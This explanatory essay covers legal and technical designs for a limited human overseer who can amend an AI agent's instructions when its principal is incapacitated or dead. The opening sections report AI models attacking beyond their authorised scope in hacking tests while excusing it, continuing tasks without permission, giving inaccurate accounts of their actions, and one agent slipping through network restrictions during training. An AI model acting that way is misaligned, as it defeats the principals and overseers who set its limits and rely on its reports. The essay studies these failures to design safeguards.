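| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra kept attacking after the testers had explicitly told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In its reasoning, it sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and then excused it, for example as harmless or because nobody had expressly forbidden it. A trustee who reads a restriction too cleverly may make the second excuse.

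The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The tasks also involved hacking, which is very different from paying a plumber. So the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Omar's agent would ignore Nadia, but it does show that a more capable model can be worse at respecting a limit, even one its instructions state plainly.

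OpenAI found a related problem in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communicating what it had done. It sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions.

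The same model had become less likely to give up on a difficult task, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that this persistence is hard to balance against staying within permitted limits. Both qualities matter more when the principal is absent. Omar would want an agent that keeps trying to find someone to fix the boiler, but not one that raises its own spending limit to pay for it. For Nadia, the inaccurate reports may be the worst of the three faults, because she would have to rely on the agent's records to learn what it had done.

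Neither article gives failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra. A different kind of test would help most here. A researcher would give an agent a standing instruction, let it work for some weeks, have a second authorised person narrow the instruction, and count how often the agent went back to the old one. The researcher should also include requests from people with no authority, because otherwise an agent that obeyed everyone would get a perfect score.

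Stopping an AI agent can take hours even when its developer is monitoring it. On 20 September 2026, during training at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

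This gives Nadia a good reason to start with the bank. A new instruction works only if the model follows it, but once the bank cancels the agent's token, the agent can't pay the plumber with that token, whatever its instructions are.

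## Could a living person hold a limited power to amend an AI agent's instructions?

A living person could hold this power if the principal names them in advance and sets limits that neither they nor the AI agent can remove. This person, a designated overseer, would have a defined power to change the agent's instructions when the principal cannot. The role suits an agent that takes a few important actions at a slow pace, such as paying a charity every month. After the principal's death, the arrangement also needs a trustee or other legal owner for the money.

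### What others have proposed

Several published designs come close, but none seems to give a living person a limited power to amend.

*A Post-Mortem Protocol for AI Agents* (2026) sets out WAKE, an open proposal in which the principal writes a succession plan for the agent. If the principal goes silent for too long, the agent tries every available way to reach them, and a person chosen in advance confirms the death. The agent then pauses its discretionary work and continues critical tasks for a limited period, after which its data goes into an archive or it shuts down permanently. Because "The dead cannot be overruled", heirs can receive information and messages but cannot change the plan.

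*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* also rules out amendment, but acknowledges the drawback. Kafka trusted his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A faithful AI agent would have done so, but Brod refused, which is why we can read *The Trial*.

In Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, an heir takes over the whole agent. It builds on ERC-7878, a real draft standard from 2025 that lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and appoint executors. After someone announces the owner's death and a waiting period passes, the tokens can pass to an heir. This moves property to a new owner but does not let anyone correct an instruction on the old owner's behalf.

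Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, considers the reverse arrangement. He and his colleague David Hirsch imagine an AI program that could advise or direct the people running a trust, or even serve as its protector. The program would be trained on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions.

The designated overseer is therefore an inference from trust law, where settlors have long given outsiders a small part of their own power.

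### A charity that closes

Suppose Irene, who lives in Detroit, sets aside $2.4 million and gives her AI agent this instruction: "On the first of each month, pay $20,000 to Northside Readers, which teaches adults in Detroit to read." The money will last ten years, ignoring interest. Irene then suffers a head injury and can no longer communicate. Two years later Northside closes. The next payment may bounce, or it may reach an account that a former manager still controls.

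Irene has named her friend Paul as designated overseer. If the charity closes, he may replace it with another that has the same purpose. He may not raise the sum or benefit personally, and each change takes effect only after 14 days.

### Who is legally responsible?

While Irene is alive, Paul can act under a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another. The power must be durable, because under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), a power that is not durable ends when the person who granted it becomes incapacitated, which is when Irene needs it.

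The document should also mention the AI agent expressly. According to JD Supra, under the uniform version of this law, someone with a power of attorney needs express authority to amend the principal's trust, and even then cannot amend it if the trust's terms forbid it. A court might not apply the same rule to software instructions, but adding a sentence that names the AI agent would avoid a dispute over whether it does.

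Every power of attorney ends when the principal dies. Irene's will should therefore leave the fund to a trustee, with Paul as protector holding the same limited power. The AI agent would work for the trustee. Lloyd Brown of Swansea University argues that AI should have only operational responsibility in a trust, because a trustee's discretion and judgment matter so much. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a law review article on investment, describes a similar division in American law, under which a trustee may delegate work but is expected to take care in choosing and supervising whoever does it. Murphy suggests making a limited liability company the trustee, with a human manager who follows the AI's directions and can catch its errors.

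Irene needs these people because nobody can sue her AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and that the law enforces those duties through remedies against the agent. A language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to being someone's agent.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests treating an ownerless AI like a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owner is out of reach. This could help an outsider whom the agent has harmed, but it wouldn't help Irene, because her agent controls only her money and anything she won would come out of it.

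*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes holding the companies that design and deploy AI agents to a fiduciary standard. Irene would then have someone to sue if the software ignored a valid change. But the company cannot judge which charity suits her, so Paul should owe the fiduciary duty for that decision.

Paul's power should therefore be fiduciary, not personal. Matthew Erskine, in Family Wealth Report, describes a "fiduciary vacuum" in some modern trusts that use AI to invest, where there may be nobody to hold accountable for a loss. Irene would be in much the same position if Paul could act as he liked.

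But Paul should not have to answer for everything the agent does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes how hard it is to hold even a company founder liable for the acts of autonomous agents he put to work. Paul did not build or choose Irene's agent. He would be sensible to refuse the job unless his liability covered only his own decisions and any failure to carry out the reviews he had agreed to.

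### When does the power begin and end?

Paul's power should begin when Irene becomes unable to act. Trust lawyers would call it a springing power. The start date needs careful wording, because one Bermuda protector's letter accidentally put his successor in office years too early.

Silence alone is weak evidence, because Irene might be travelling. As in WAKE, silence should only cause the software to try to contact her. Paul should also need a doctor's letter and confirmation from someone with nothing to gain, such as Irene's lawyer. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* has a useful rule that stronger evidence shortens the time allowed for a challenge. Paul might have to wait two days if he has a court order and two weeks if he has only the doctor's letter.

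An impostor could forge the letter or pretend to be Paul. But Paul's power is far less tempting than control of the whole agent, which someone could gain through a false report of death in Hu and Fangting's fictional system. A successful impostor could only send $20,000 a month to another literacy charity, after two weeks' notice to people who know the real Paul. The impostor might set up a fake charity, so Irene should require any new charity to have been on an official register for at least three years.

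A bank also needs a way to check who Paul is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person. If the register also recorded Paul's name and the limits of his power, the bank could look them up. For now, Irene should give the bank a copy of the document while she is well.

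Irene may also recover. Under *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, any authenticated sign of life from the principal defeats a claim that she is dead. That makes sense for death but is risky for incapacity, because anyone holding Irene's phone could send an authenticated message, and she might unlock it herself without understanding what she was approving. It would be safer if such a message only froze Paul's pending changes, and Irene regained full control only when her doctor or lawyer confirmed that she had recovered. Payments already made to a new charity should stand, because the charity will probably have spent the money, but Irene could choose a different charity for future payments.

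### Which instructions can Paul change?

| Instruction | Can Paul change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's name and bank details | Yes, if the charity closes | They are the part most likely to go out of date |
| The $20,000 | No | A larger sum would use up the fund sooner |
| Teaching adults in Detroit to read | No | It is the purpose his power exists to serve |
| Wording that a new AI model misreads | Yes, if the meaning stays the same | The provider may replace the model without asking Irene |
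| The rules about Paul himself | No | A protector in South Carolina made himself harder to remove |

Writing these limits into the agent's instructions is not enough, because advanced models have ignored plain limits in tests. Irene can enforce the most important limit through her bank. A standing order could move $20,000 a month from her main account to a second one. The agent would have access only to the second account, so rewriting its instructions could not release the rest of the fund.

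But money would build up in the second account whenever payments stopped, reaching $60,000 after three missed payments. Irene should therefore state whether a new charity may receive the missed payments. She could reasonably allow this, because it would not increase the total she meant to give.

A small change in wording can also affect the agent's other work, since the model processes all its instructions together. If Paul writes "treat City Literacy as the replacement for Northside", the agent might forward Northside's private correspondence to the new charity. The prototype in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* lets people test how their agent behaves in invented situations and then revise their instructions. Paul should test his amendment the same way during the 14 days.

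### What standard should he apply?

Paul should ask whether the new charity serves the purpose Irene wrote down, because evidence of what she would probably have wanted will weaken over time. Irene can make his job much easier by adding her reason, such as "my father never learned to read, and it shamed him all his life".

An AI trained on Irene's messages could also guide Paul by acting as what Murphy calls a "living letter of wishes" and telling him what she would have done. But it could give a confident answer to a question Irene never considered. Paul would do better to ask it to find the email in which she explained why she chose Northside, because he can read that himself.

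### Should he amend, veto or only suspend?

If Paul had only a veto, he could reject the agent's suggestions but not make his own, so the agent would in effect choose the shortlist. If he could only suspend payments, he could stop money going to a closed charity, but that money would not be used to teach anyone to read.

Irene therefore needs someone who can amend the agent's instructions. A mistaken amendment usually does more damage than a mistaken veto, so Paul should be able to suspend payments immediately, but an amendment should take effect only after 14 days, so that other people have time to object.

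Suspension can do harm too, if the charity is still open and has staff to pay. It should end after 30 days unless Paul has proposed an amendment or shown that there is still a problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also recommends treating a suspended agent differently from a retired one and preserving the records of both. If someone later accuses Paul of stopping payments without good reason, those records may settle the matter.

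The 14-day wait suits Irene's agent because it makes one payment a month, so the delay normally makes one payment to the charity late. The wait would be useless for an agent that bought $50 of advertising every minute, which would spend $1,008,000 before an amendment took effect. An overseer could suspend that agent at once, but only after noticing the problem. A fast agent needs a spending cap that stops it automatically, and the overseer's main job should be deciding whether to restart it.

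### How closely should he watch?

Irene should require Paul to read the bank statement every month, check the charity's registration every quarter and write down what he found. An overseer who has no duty to check has a reason not to, as the Missouri case about Robert McLean's trust showed. If the work takes an hour a month and Paul charges $100 an hour, it costs $1,200 a year, or 0.5% of the $240,000 that the agent pays out.

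Paul should not rely on the agent's own reports for these checks, because they can be wrong or incomplete even if the agent isn't deceptive. The agent might record every payment as successful because the bank accepted it, even though Northside had stopped teaching months earlier. If Paul asks for possible replacements, the agent might list three charities and leave out the best one because its website is badly written.

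The bank should therefore send its statements directly to Paul, and he should speak to a new charity's staff before choosing it. The agent can still help him search. Irene should not excuse Paul for relying on the agent's information, even though the Uniform Directed Trust Act generally excuses a director who relies on a trustee's. A trustee that misleads a protector may have to pay for the loss, but the agent can't, so Paul needs a reason to check what it tells him.

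### Who can object?

This is where an ordinary AI account differs most from a trust. The people learning to read at Northside have no right to Irene's money, and Irene is unable to complain. Paul owes her fiduciary duties under the power of attorney, but someone still has to discover a breach and take it to court. A person who has only shared a password with a friend has even less protection.

Irene should therefore name people who can object, perhaps her daughter Clara and her lawyer. She should choose them in advance because a claim can fail if the wrong person brings it, as happened when a Texas settlor sued her trust's protector. Paul would send each proposal to both of them, and a written objection from either within the 14 days would stop the change.

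A retired charity lawyer could then decide the dispute within 30 days for a fixed fee of $2,000. The lawyer should decide whether the new charity serves Irene's written purpose. If the test were whether Paul's choice is reasonable, Paul would win nearly every time. Paul should sign an agreement to accept the result, so that a court has a contract to enforce.

Clara may object for her own benefit, especially if she would inherit whatever the charities don't receive. Her objection should therefore delay the payments without cancelling them, and the money should stay in the second account during the dispute.

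After Irene's death, the trust would give a court much clearer authority over Paul. In the United States, a state attorney general can usually also act to protect a charitable trust, which partly makes up for the lack of a beneficiary who can sue.

### Three changes to the payments

| | Choose another adult literacy charity in Detroit | Raise the payment to $25,000 | Choose a children's reading charity in Detroit |
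|---|---|---|---|
| Same purpose? | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Same sum? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gain to Paul | None | None | None |
| Result | Takes effect after 14 days | Forbidden | Clara objects, and an outsider decides |

Northside closes on 10 March. Paul reads the announcement two days later and suspends the payment due on 1 April. He finds City Literacy, which has taught adults in a Detroit library for eleven years. He visits a class, checks the official register and confirms that nobody in his family is connected to the charity. On 20 March he sends his proposal to Clara and the lawyer, who do not object. The change takes effect on 3 April, and City Literacy receives its first $20,000 two days after the usual date.

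City Literacy later asks for $25,000 a month because its rent has gone up. The request may be reasonable, and Irene might have agreed to it, but Paul has no power to grant it. When Northside closed, the fund had $1.92 million left, enough for eight years at $20,000 a month but less than six and a half at $25,000. Irene ruled out letting Paul choose between helping more now and helping for longer. Even if he rewrote the instruction, the monthly transfer would not cover the larger payments.

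The ban on personal benefit is harder to enforce through a bank. Suppose City Literacy had offered Paul's son a job if Paul chose it. The charity would still have the right purpose and the payment would still be $20,000, so no automatic check would detect the offer. But Paul would break the proper purpose rule if he chose the charity to get his son the job. If Paul learns of such a connection, he should disclose it and let the retired lawyer decide.

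Now suppose Northside was the last charity in Detroit teaching adults to read. Paul proposes a Detroit charity that teaches children. On the ninth day Clara objects, because she would rather support an adult literacy charity in Flint. Both positions are reasonable, since Paul is preserving the choice of city and Clara the focus on adults.

Courts had a similar problem with the Buck Trust, which Murphy discusses. Beryl Buck left needy people in one California county a fortune, which then grew enormously in value. The trustees wanted to help people in other counties too, so the courts had to work out how much the original county had mattered to her.

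Irene gave as her reason a father who never learned to read, which suggests that she cared more about adult learners than about Detroit. The retired lawyer should therefore probably reject Paul's proposal. Paul could then propose the Flint charity, but only if Irene's document allowed him to look outside Detroit when no exact match existed. If she had written that she wanted to repay the city that took her family in, Paul's first choice would have been stronger. She could have avoided the dispute by stating whether Detroit or the learners should come first.

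### Who takes over from Paul?

Irene's fund lasts only ten years, so one or two named successors should be enough. She should ask them before naming them. Hu and Fangting list refusal as an open problem in their design, because an heir may not want the agent and everyone else may refuse it too. If every successor refuses, Irene's lawyer could appoint someone.

The AI agent should have no part in that choice, for the same reason a trustee should not inherit the powers of the protector meant to check it. While Irene has no overseer, the agent should keep paying the existing charity, and nobody should be able to amend its instructions. If that charity closes too, the money can wait in the second account.

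### Where the comparison with trusts breaks down

A trustee can check a protector by questioning a decision, as the old trustees did in *Piedmont*, or by going to court. Irene's agent might carry out a corrupt change simply because it came from Paul's account, and it cannot ask a judge for advice.

The agent's developer could train it to refuse suspicious changes, but it might then refuse good ones too. The agent would do better to send its concerns to Clara and the lawyer and let them decide whether to object. They have to provide much of the scrutiny that a trust would get from its trustee.

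Trust law also fills gaps a settlor leaves. A statute may supply rules on a protector's duties, pay and replacement. If Irene's agent operates outside a trust and she forgets to address one of these points, there may be no ready answer.

Other people may not know that the agent's instructions have changed. Under ordinary agency law, an agent's acts can bind its principal if they fall within the agent's apparent authority, the authority it reasonably seems to have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the doctrine does not strictly fit a language model, although the facts can look very similar when someone has given the model credentials and presented it as acting for them. If Irene's agent has been ordering books for Northside, Paul should tell the bookseller when that stops. Otherwise the shop might fill another order and expect Irene to pay.

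Software can enforce a notice period more reliably than a trust deed can. A protector can sign a deed without giving the required notice, and the family may discover it only later. An application can block Paul's change until the fourteenth day has passed, provided that neither Paul nor the agent can change that setting.

### Is there a simpler option?

| Approach | What happens when Northside closes | Main weakness |
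|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Payments stop on the next expiry date | It ends useful instructions too |
| Suspension only | Someone stops the payments and the money waits | Nobody can choose a new charity |
| Provider control | The AI company may stop the agent | The company may not know or care about Irene's purpose |
| Designated overseer | Paul chooses a new charity | It needs planning and a trustworthy person |

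Automatic expiry is the best choice for most people. It costs almost nothing and does not depend on finding someone like Paul. If the agent's authority lapsed whenever Irene went three months without renewing it, she would lose about three payments, or $60,000, to a closed charity. But the same rule would have stopped payments to Northside soon after her injury, almost two years before it closed.

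A power only to suspend suits a principal who will probably return within a few weeks. The holder has little opportunity to abuse it, and Irene could make any permanent decisions herself when she recovered. The power becomes less useful the longer she is away.

The provider should be able to stop an agent that is causing harm, but it would be a poor guardian of Irene's wishes because it could change its policies while she is unconscious and unable to object. *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) describes how Microsoft used to let families recover a dead relative's account data by presenting a death certificate. Microsoft ended this process without a public announcement and now requires a valid subpoena or court order before it will consider a request.

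A provider may also have commercial reasons to keep an absent person's account active. In December 2025 Meta obtained a patent on an AI system that could imitate a social media user, even a dead one, by liking posts and writing comments. The patent does not show that Meta will build the system, but Bennett and Bennett are right that a company's interest in keeping an account active conflicts with a family's interest in deciding when the activity should stop.

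For a fund as large as Irene's, the best arrangement is probably an overseer, with automatic expiry as a backstop. Paul would confirm once a year that he was still willing and able to serve. If he did not, and no successor took over within 60 days, the agent would lose its access to the bank account. The remaining money would stay in the account until Irene recovered. If she died, it would go to the trustee named in her will.
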